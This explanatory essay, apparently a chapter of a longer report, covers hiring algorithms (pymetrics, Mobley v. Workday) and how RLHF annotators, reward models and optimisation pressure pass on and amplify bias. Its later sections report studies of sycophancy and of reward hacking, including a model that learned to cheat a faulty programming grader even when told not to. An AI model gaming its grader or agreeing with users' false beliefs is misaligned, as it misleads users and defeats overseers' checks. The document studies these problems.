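Examining each position separately makes a single employer's choices easier to see. Under US guidance, adverse impact exists when a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be due to chance. pymetrics had published an analysis of this kind using combined data from all its clients and found nothing to prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, and the second rate is 90% of the first.

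Pooling can conceal large differences, as in this example with two positions.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Position B | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 0.91 |

Position A fails the four-fifths test badly, but the combined figures pass easily. A Black applicant for Position A gains nothing from the better odds at Position B.

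When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). This count is corrected for the positions that would show adverse impact by chance when hundreds are tested. Without the correction, 136 positions showed it. The 82 positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

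The researchers also found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions. The shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because far more Asian people applied. Gender alone made little difference. Combining positions by type of occupation again hid nearly all these disparities, except those affecting Black and Asian applicants for jobs in architecture and engineering.

The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before employers used it. Outside researchers inspected seven of the models in a study that pymetrics funded and confirmed that its training process constrained these differences. A model can meet this constraint in development and still violate it in use, for instance if applicants differ from the people whose results pymetrics used for testing.

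It is hard to tell whether human recruiters would have done better, because the available figures measure different things. Kline and his colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of the jobs in their experiment, which compared applicants who were otherwise alike. The pymetrics figure compares real groups of applicants who may have differed in other ways. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The pymetrics study also couldn't establish whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, and it probably missed some cases of adverse impact because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

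Testing each position can still miss a manager's quirk if it affects all racial groups equally, as with the lender that declined every restaurant owner. A preference for risk-takers could go unnoticed this way.

### How inconsistent screeners can help a model

Some evidence from hiring favors encoding. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model can correct its judges' bias if their decisions are noisy enough. Averaging removes passing errors from a model that copies decisions, but Cowgill's argument is about a model that learns from results. Noise helps such a model because it lets through people whom a consistent screener would always have refused, and the model can then learn from their results.

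Suppose 5,000 graduates of little-known colleges apply to a company whose résumé screener thinks poorly of such colleges. A perfectly consistent screener interviews none of them, so a model trained on interview results has no evidence against the screener's opinion. A less consistent screener interviews 100 of them when in a good mood. If 30% of those pass the interview, compared with 20% of candidates from famous colleges, the model can learn that graduates of little-known colleges are more likely to pass.

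A model trained to copy the same screener's decisions would instead reject the whole group, so whether the inconsistency helps these graduates depends on what the developer trains the model to predict.

Cowgill's theory also implies that larger biases take less noise to correct. If a screener tends to reject excellent people, those who get through by chance do much better than everyone else, so a handful of them is enough to reveal the bias. Small biases take many more such exceptions to reveal. With enough noise, a model can also overcome some bias in how interviewers grade candidates. Eliminating bias completely takes extreme conditions, and Cowgill expects algorithms only to reduce it in most cases.

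Cowgill tested the theory in a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. The algorithm then overrode the human screeners' decisions for randomly chosen applicants and gave them an interview. The algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely to pass and receive a job offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. The improvement came mostly from unconventional candidates, such as those without a degree from an elite college or a referral from an employee. The screeners had judged such candidates most inconsistently in the past.

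This is good evidence that training on a biased team's records need not reproduce the bias. But it comes from one company and one kind of job, and the result depends on the company having recorded what happened to the exceptions. The pymetrics models had no comparable source of correction. Their examples of success were people the employer had already hired, so they included no one of a type it had never hired.

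A more recent field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, used interviews that applicants recorded without an interviewer present. The researchers followed the applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did. The recruiters' assessments also showed several cognitive biases. But success in finding work depends partly on other employers' preferences, so a tool could score well on this measure by predicting prejudices that many employers share.

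### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched court case on these questions is against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use its personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage Black, female, older and disabled applicants. They claim that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing staff and so may reproduce existing biases (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing.

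Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately hurts a protected group, whatever its purpose.

In May 2025 Lin had to decide whether people over 40 could pursue their age claim together. Workday argued that they had too little in common, because its customers choose whether to switch on the AI features and the effect of some features would depend on who already worked for each employer. In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin held that the plaintiffs had alleged a "unified policy", in which a Workday AI system rates candidates for employers or filters them out. The same evidence could show for all of them whether that system disadvantages older people. Lin accepted that the effect might be stronger at some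 employers and absent at others, as it might be in different regions of a national company.

Lin distinguished Workday's judgment from that of its customers. Rejected applicants belong in the group if Workday's AI contributes to the assessment, but not if the software, like a spreadsheet, only applies criteria that the employer has picked. That distinction is hard to apply to a tool that learns from an employer's own staff, because the employer supplies the examples and the vendor decides how the tool learns from them. The complaint describes such a tool, a connection to pymetrics, although Workday told the court that this feature only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

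The order also explains that older applicants can have a case without proving they would have got the job, because their alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. They need to show this injury to seek a change in Workday's practices, while a claim for damages may depend on each person's qualifications.

Workday objected that the group would be enormous, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020. This widely quoted number is Workday's own estimate, and it counts applications, not people, including applications that no AI assessed. The court said the group's definition would exclude many of these applicants, and it would not refuse to notify people merely because the alleged discrimination was widespread. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, so the court did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

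In 2026 most of the rulings went against Workday, but they decided who may sue and under which laws, not whether the plaintiffs are right. On 6 March Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had argued partly that Congress once considered saying so explicitly and did not. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this argument weak given decades of contrary decisions. On 22 June Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. In the same ruling Lin dismissed a new claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the court had not given permission to add it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal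 the age question early, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Workday may therefore know more than the plaintiffs about whether its tools treat groups differently. The plaintiffs also can't count on much help from the federal government, which supported them earlier in the case. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to pull back from disparate impact cases, though individuals can still bring them (Maynard Nexsen, *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, 2026).

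On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says that two different companies built the three features now in dispute and trained them on different data, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI assessed them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. A hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027.

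Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. If that is right, a long run of rejections is poor evidence of what the software did. The volume of applications supports the same conclusion. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that average chance of success, independently of the others, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. Applicants with below-average prospects would get none far more often. Mobley's experience is consistent with a biased tool, but the plaintiffs need data on how the tools scored different groups to show that such a tool was responsible.

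The pymetrics findings suggest that how the plaintiffs analyse such data could matter a great deal. Workday wants the court to examine employers' decisions job by job, which would make it very difficult for thousands of people to sue together because they need to show a common pattern. The 2025 order allows the plaintiffs to look for a net effect across employers. In the pymetrics data, dozens of individual positions failed the four-fifths test even though the net effect passed it. If Workday's tools behave similarly, pooled figures could make them look harmless even though applicants to some employers have a strong complaint.

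## Whose judgment does a language model's reward signal carry?

Annotators compare a language model's answers by following instructions that the developer's researchers wrote. A reward model learns from the annotators' choices and produces the scores that train the language model. The reward model starts out as a language model with existing biases. A quirk in the scores could therefore come from the annotators, the researchers or the model that the reward model was built from.

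### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers give annotators one of three different jobs, often without making clear which. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

An annotator's first job is to stand in for the system's designers and try to choose as they would if they had the time. A designer who disagrees with an annotator's choice can overrule it.

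The second is evidence. Annotators provide information the designers lack, which may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers are being irrational if they ignore good evidence.

The third is authority, in which annotators settle a question because of who they are, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority, but a random and representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

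The job determines what counts as an error. Suppose a project's annotators tend to choose answers laid out as numbered lists.

| Annotators' job | Their liking for lists is an error if | The developer should choose people |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | the designers don't share it | who agree with the designers |
| Give evidence about facts | it leads them to pick less accurate answers | who know the subject |
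| Give evidence about public opinion | the public doesn't share it | who represent the public or understand its views |
| Exercise authority | the group doesn't represent the public | at random from the population |

The right quality checks also depend on whether annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment or to act as an independent authority. Comparing their choices with the designers' own works in the first case, but it destroys the independence needed in the second. Measuring how often annotators agree with each other makes sense if there is one right answer, but little sense if the aim is to record the views of a divided public.

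Coyne finds that real projects often give annotators conflicting jobs. An instruction to pick "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers doesn't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's, which may be one reason they disagree so often. A company can also mislead the public by claiming to rely on independent judgments while screening annotators for agreement with its staff, which makes it appear to share responsibility that it has kept.

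Coyne would split up the work. The designers could decide on tone, experts could check medical facts, and a representative group could decide how a model handles political controversies. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each kind of judgment counts.

### Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers

Coyne classes three early OpenAI papers as extension, and they show how one company came to select annotators for agreement with its researchers.

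In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from the contractor Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. The annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the posts.

The summarisation model that Ziegler and colleagues trained on annotators' judgments mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They also suspected that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick. This shortcut was fairly reliable, since 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate.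 But the researchers had intended a different standard, and they warned that testing a model with the same annotators who trained it would not reveal such a mismatch.

OpenAI supervised its annotators much more closely on the next project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted summaries that were good "according to our judgments". They gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, monitored how often the annotators agreed with the researchers, and fired the lowest performers. They also paid by the hour, so annotators earned nothing extra by rushing.

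On one set of paired summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so they had no single judgment for the annotators to copy. Their agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have corrected careless choices, but it may also have led some researchers to defer to others.

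Selecting annotators who agreed with the researchers had limited benefits, even by the researchers' own standard. Excluding the choices of annotators who agreed with the researchers less often did not make the reward model more accurate. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one choice per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

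*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive content. The researchers compared the candidates' results with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, alongside other criteria.

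A cutoff like this can exclude a point of view along with careless work. Suppose the researchers and 70 of 100 candidates like thorough answers, the other 30 like brief ones, and length decides a fifth of the test comparisons. All the candidates are equally careful and follow their own taste 85% of the time, so the 70 agree with the researchers 85% of the time. The other 30 agree with the researchers on only 15% of the comparisons that length decides and 85% of the rest, or 71% overall. On a long test, a strict 75% cutoff would exclude nearly all of the 30, and the reward model would learn almost entirely from people who like thorough answers.

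InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had made opinion more uniform, the screened group would be expected to agree more often than the other group. But agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are and how carefully people work, so screening could still have narrowed the range of opinion somewhat.

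Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The gap is small, so most of what the models learned was probably common to the annotators rather than peculiar to one person. However, all the groups worked for the same researchers, so a preference that came from the researchers' instructions could have appeared in every group.

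InstructGPT's hedging may be an example. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model listed unpredictable factors and did not predict the result. The researchers suspect that this habit came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, that brief instruction to about 40 people affected the model's answers to questions that none of those people had seen.

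### How reliable are the ratings?

A developer can check whether annotators agree with themselves instead of comparing them with researchers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two public collections of ratings on a 100-point scale. People rated chatbots' answers in PRISM and how harmful requests to an AI would be in PluriHarms.

One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. When PRISM annotators rated nearly identical exchanges, their two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of cases. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points.

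These variations do not seem to be random, so they may not cancel out over many ratings the way a loan officer's moods largely do. In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators also tended to be more permissive. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

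The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary, while someone who makes finer distinctions in the middle of the scale may not. A filter for consistency could therefore favour people with severe views as well as careful people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little about who was inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

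Consistent annotators can also interpret the same word differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would rate the same answer the same way twice, but they would keep disagreeing with each other about the same kinds of answer. This disagreement is stable pattern noise, and a reward model trained mostly on one annotator's ratings would score answers according to that person's interpretation.

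Working conditions may also affect ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that time pressure encourages snap judgments, and annotators can work faster by checking for copied sentences, as some may have done in the 2019 study. But neither study varied pay or deadlines to measure the effect on a model, so an effect on deployed models is plausible but has not been measured.

### Quirks in finished reward models

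Researchers can also test a reward model directly by changing one feature of an answer and seeing whether the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, which differed mainly in that feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would be similar in both.

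Human judges picked the better answer in each pair, and four reward models scored both. The models' scores differed from the human majority's choice in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. The models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but the judges preferred lists about as often, so by their standard this preference was mostly not an error.

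All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Their preference for jargon was much weaker, at 54.4%.

The models had turned such tendencies into preferences that the human judges did not share. In the altered pairs, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, while a reward model clearly favoured them. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the people and +0.36 for the model.

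A possible explanation is that some features occur together in ordinary answers. If knowledgeable answers contain more jargon, annotators who choose them for their knowledge will also tend to choose jargon. A reward model can then learn to reward jargon itself, including in answers that lack the knowledge. This can happen even if no annotator made an error of judgment.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence that the training data matter when they trained models further on comparisons in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, and improved most for vagueness and jargon. For lists and excessive agreement, it rose by about four or five percentage points because the models learned to penalize those features too heavily.

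The same thing seems to have happened with length in some of the best current reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, four of which were at or near the top of a public ranking. It compared their scores on school maths problems for a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. The fifth, older model favoured padding. Several of the newer ones, trained on data chosen to discourage wordiness, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

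The models also penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. InstructGPT seems to have learned to hedge, so a universal human preference for confidence or caution can't explain both results.

Fein and colleagues could correct some of these quirks without retraining the model. Inside a reward model, each answer becomes a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists separately for answers with and without a feature, such as padding. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from each new answer before the model scored it:

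corrected h = h − (p·h)p

Here the number p·h measures how far the answer lies in the direction p. The method reduced the quirks involving length and uncertainty, and for some models it also reduced a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list of options. It hardly affected general performance. Average accuracy on a standard test fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at most.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. The researchers took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement could not fix this without side effects, such as making a model less likely to side with users who were right.

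Fein and colleagues also classified sensitivity to writing style as hard to correct. Scores rise or fall depending on how closely an answer resembles the output of particular language models. The effect was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of models.

### Preferences that came from no annotator

Three of these five reward models were trained the same way but started from different language models. They favoured users' wrong answers 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Differences between annotators can't explain this spread, but model size might, since the model with the highest rate was by far the smallest.

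Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how much the base model, the language model a reward model starts from, affects the reward model's scores. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored the words in its vocabulary. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

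Different training data might have caused this, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model from a small Llama model and another from a small Gemma model, saving a copy of each every 1,000 steps. Both were trained with the same settings and the same human preference data, so the annotators' contribution was identical.

With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed during roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. In further runs with different amounts of data, largely closing the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Even with that much data, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others.

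The Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before anyone turned them into reward models, even in the versions trained only to predict text. This is strong evidence that the difference did not come from the annotators. It presumably came from the text the models learned to predict, which reflects the views of a vast number of writers and the developers' choices about what to include.

It is less clear how much such leanings matter in ordinary use, because one-word answers are a narrow test. A model that scores "freedom" above "love" won't necessarily show the same preference when it compares essays. But Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which somewhat longer answers followed similar patterns. Their comparison of Llama and Gemma can't detect a leaning that both models share. The annotators did have an influence, because training on their choices brought the two models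 closer together.

A quirk in a reward model is therefore not enough evidence to blame an annotator. If the quirk came from one team's choices, it should appear in reward models trained on those choices, whatever their base model, and weaken when the models are trained on another team's choices instead.

### Written principles

A small team can also put its judgment into written instructions, as the InstructGPT researchers did for their annotators. They told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, and reversed that priority for the final tests. Each decision by these few researchers affected the choices of all the annotators.

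Developers can also have a language model apply such principles without annotators. In constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them best. Coyne sees two sources of judgment here. The designers' preferences enter through the principles, which are usually more specific than an instruction to avoid harm. The language model then interprets the principles in each case, drawing on the text it originally learned from. The training signal can therefore carry the quirks of both the designers and the base model.

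Written principles have the advantage that people can read and challenge them. A preference for jargon is much harder to notice in thousands of comparisons than in a sentence asking for technical language. Rewriting that sentence is also easier than collecting thousands of new comparisons.

One person can have far more influence over a principle than over a large set of comparisons. Suppose three people write the principles for an assistant, and the most cautious of them insists that it recommend seeing a doctor whenever a user mentions a symptom. As one of 40 annotators with equal workloads, this person would have made one in 40 of the choices, and the others would mostly have outweighed them. But the principle applies their view to every comparison that involves a symptom. Every copy of the finished model has the same training, so millions of people with a mild cold could get the same unnecessary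 advice.

In collective constitutional AI, a group outside the developer, such as one that represents the public, chooses the principles. This gives the principles a better claim to authority, though a language model still has to interpret them. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from choices that annotators have already made, which could put into words a preference the annotators didn't know they had.

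## How does training turn a slight preference into a habit?

A quirk in a reward model does no harm while it only affects scores. But when a developer trains a language model to earn high scores, the training makes any feature that earns even a tiny bonus more common in the model's responses.

Suppose 5% of a language model's answers contain a sailing metaphor. Forty annotators each compare the same number of pairs of answers. One of them loves sailing and always chooses the answer with the metaphor, while the other 39 don't care. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the one with the metaphor will win 51.25% of the time. How common such metaphors become depends largely on how strongly the training pushes the model towards high scores.

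### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, a developer has to assume some relation between the two. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. The formula also works backwards. If annotators choose A with probability p, the gap between the scores is

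r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Statisticians call the right-hand side the log-odds. For the sailing metaphor, p is 0.5125, so an answer that contains one gets a bonus of about 0.05 points. If eight of the 40 annotators loved sailing, answers with the metaphor would win 60% of the time and the bonus would be about 0.41.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this reasoning to explain why language models often become more sycophantic after training on human preferences. By sycophancy they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. For pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, they prove that a reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are above zero.

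A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.1 because the fawning answers lose so heavily.

The proof assumes unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If the choices fit only roughly, the conclusion still holds when the annotators' bias is large compared with the misfit. With limited data, chance can hide a small preference. To tell 51.25% from an even split, a developer would need several thousand comparisons in which only one of the two answers had a sailing metaphor.

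### From scores to habits

Training usually weighs high scores against the penalty for drifting from the original model. The balance depends on a number, β, which measures the optimization pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. If training struck the balance perfectly, the result would be

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

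where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Every answer keeps some of its old probability, but high scores multiply it.

Now suppose that answers with a quirk earn a fixed bonus, δ, and are otherwise just like the rest. Training multiplies the odds of the quirk by e^(βδ). If it started in 5% of answers, its new share is

new share = 0.05 × e^(βδ) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(βδ))

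| βδ | Odds of the quirk multiplied by | Answers with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 3 | 20 | 51% |
| 5 | 148 | 89% |

The sailing enthusiast's bonus of 0.05 makes βδ equal to 1 when β is 20 and 3 when β is 60. In this idealised case, strong enough training makes one annotator's taste appear in half of all answers, even though the other 39 annotators were indifferent to it.

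The effect also compounds if a developer uses each trained model as the starting point for the next and trains on the same scores. With βδ at 1 in each round, the quirk's share rises from 5% to 12.5% after one round, 28% after two and 51% after three. The penalty for drifting doesn't prevent this, because it measures only the distance from the latest starting point.

A developer can also select for high scores without training the model, by having it write several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. If answers with the quirk always score higher than those without it, the chosen answer will lack the quirk only when all the candidates do. When 5% of answers have the quirk, the chance that all 16 candidates lack it is 0.95^16, or 44%, so the quirk appears in 56% of the chosen answers. The size of the bonus doesn't matter as long as it always decides which answer is chosen. In practice,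 answers also differ in quality, and a bonus of 0.05 would often be too small to change the choice.

### When the effect vanishes or reverses

Shapira and colleagues also derive a condition for cases where all else is not equal. Count each of the original model's answers as 1 if it has the quirk and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the quirk's share = covariance of the quirk with e^(βr) / average of e^(βr)

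where r is an answer's score. The covariance is positive if answers with the quirk have a higher e^(βr) on average than the others, and training then makes the quirk more common. If it is negative, the quirk becomes rarer. For the example with βδ at 1, the covariance is 0.082 and the average is 1.086, which gives the rise of 7.5 percentage points from 5% to 12.5%.

Under weak pressure, training makes a quirk more common if answers with it score higher on average, and rarer if they score lower. Suppose sailing metaphors turn up mainly in rambling answers, which score a full point less than concise ones. The bonus of 0.05 is too small to make up for that, so training will make the metaphors rarer even though no annotator disliked them.

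The effect also disappears if the original model always or never shows the quirk, because there are then no responses with and without it for the scores to separate. Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident enough of a fact to ignore the user's opinion has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

Strong pressure can make a favored quirk rarer, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Suppose 5% of answers contain a sailing metaphor, and all of these score 1. Of the plain answers, 99% score 0 and 1% are brilliant and score 5. When β is 0.5, the metaphor's share rises to 7.2%. When β is 2, it falls to 0.2%, because the brilliant plain answers now make up nearly all of the output. A quirk that lowers the average score can also take over if a few of the answers that have it score extremely well.

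### Testing the theory on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score sycophantic answers higher than corrections. They used factual questions on which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

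The researchers then divided the questions by whether agreement had scored higher. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per question grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

This test was fairly easy to pass because reward scores were used both to sort the questions and to pick the answers, although the answers used for sorting came from a different language model. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training, which fits the theory but could have other causes. None of the experiments measured a bias in annotators and then traced it through to a finished model.

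Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. With a fixed bonus and all else equal, λ is exactly δ, so the penalty cancels the bonus and nothing more. They prove that of all the models no more sycophantic than the original, this penalty produces the one closest to what training would have produced anyway. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from the scores.

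They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion, and training could also exploit the detector's errors. A developer also has to know which quirk to penalise, and although sycophancy is well known, few developers would think to check for sailing metaphors.

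### How optimization differs from imitation

When a model imitates people, what happens to an error depends on how often people made it. A model that makes each choice as often as people do would use the sailing metaphor 5% of the time. A model that always gives the most likely answer would probably drop it, just as a yes-or-no model drops refusals that a judge makes only occasionally.

Training reinforces any answer that scores well, whether the answer is good or the score is wrong. In effect, it searches for the scorer's mistakes, though nobody intends this. A reward model could be right about 99% of ordinary answers and still be a poor guide if training leads the language model to write mostly the kind of answer the reward model gets wrong.

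Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving an AI judge known biases. One language model scored answers against a list of criteria, and a second added a 0.5 bonus whenever it detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout. The researchers trained a small model separately with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

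In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On a separate test of following instructions, the model rewarded for self-praise fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, while the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3.

Exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps. It began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. On the health questions, good answers were about as likely as bad ones to contain a blessing, and exploitation of that bonus began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and exploitation began only at step 460. The covariance condition predicts this pattern, because training on quality alone already makes a feature of good answers more common.

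The two runs without exploitation were those with the blessing bonus on instructions and the layout bonus on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them, and that longer training might have changed the result.

Training can make a model habitually exploit a flaw in its grader even if it almost never did so before. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader gave full marks to any solution that came with its own test function, as long as that function ran without an error. Before training, the model cheated in this way on 0.0% of the test problems. After training, it cheated on 42% to 55% of them, depending on its instructions, and on 54% when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

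Training can only reinforce what a model does, so the model must have tried the trick at least occasionally during training. An ordinary penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the cheating, but also most of the improvement in real programming. A developer who lowers the optimization pressure to protect a model from the scorer's mistakes therefore also loses some of the benefit of what the scorer gets right.

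Fein and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to writing style, so in training, a language model that shares a reward model's base might also earn high scores for its style without writing better answers.

### The GPT-4o rollback

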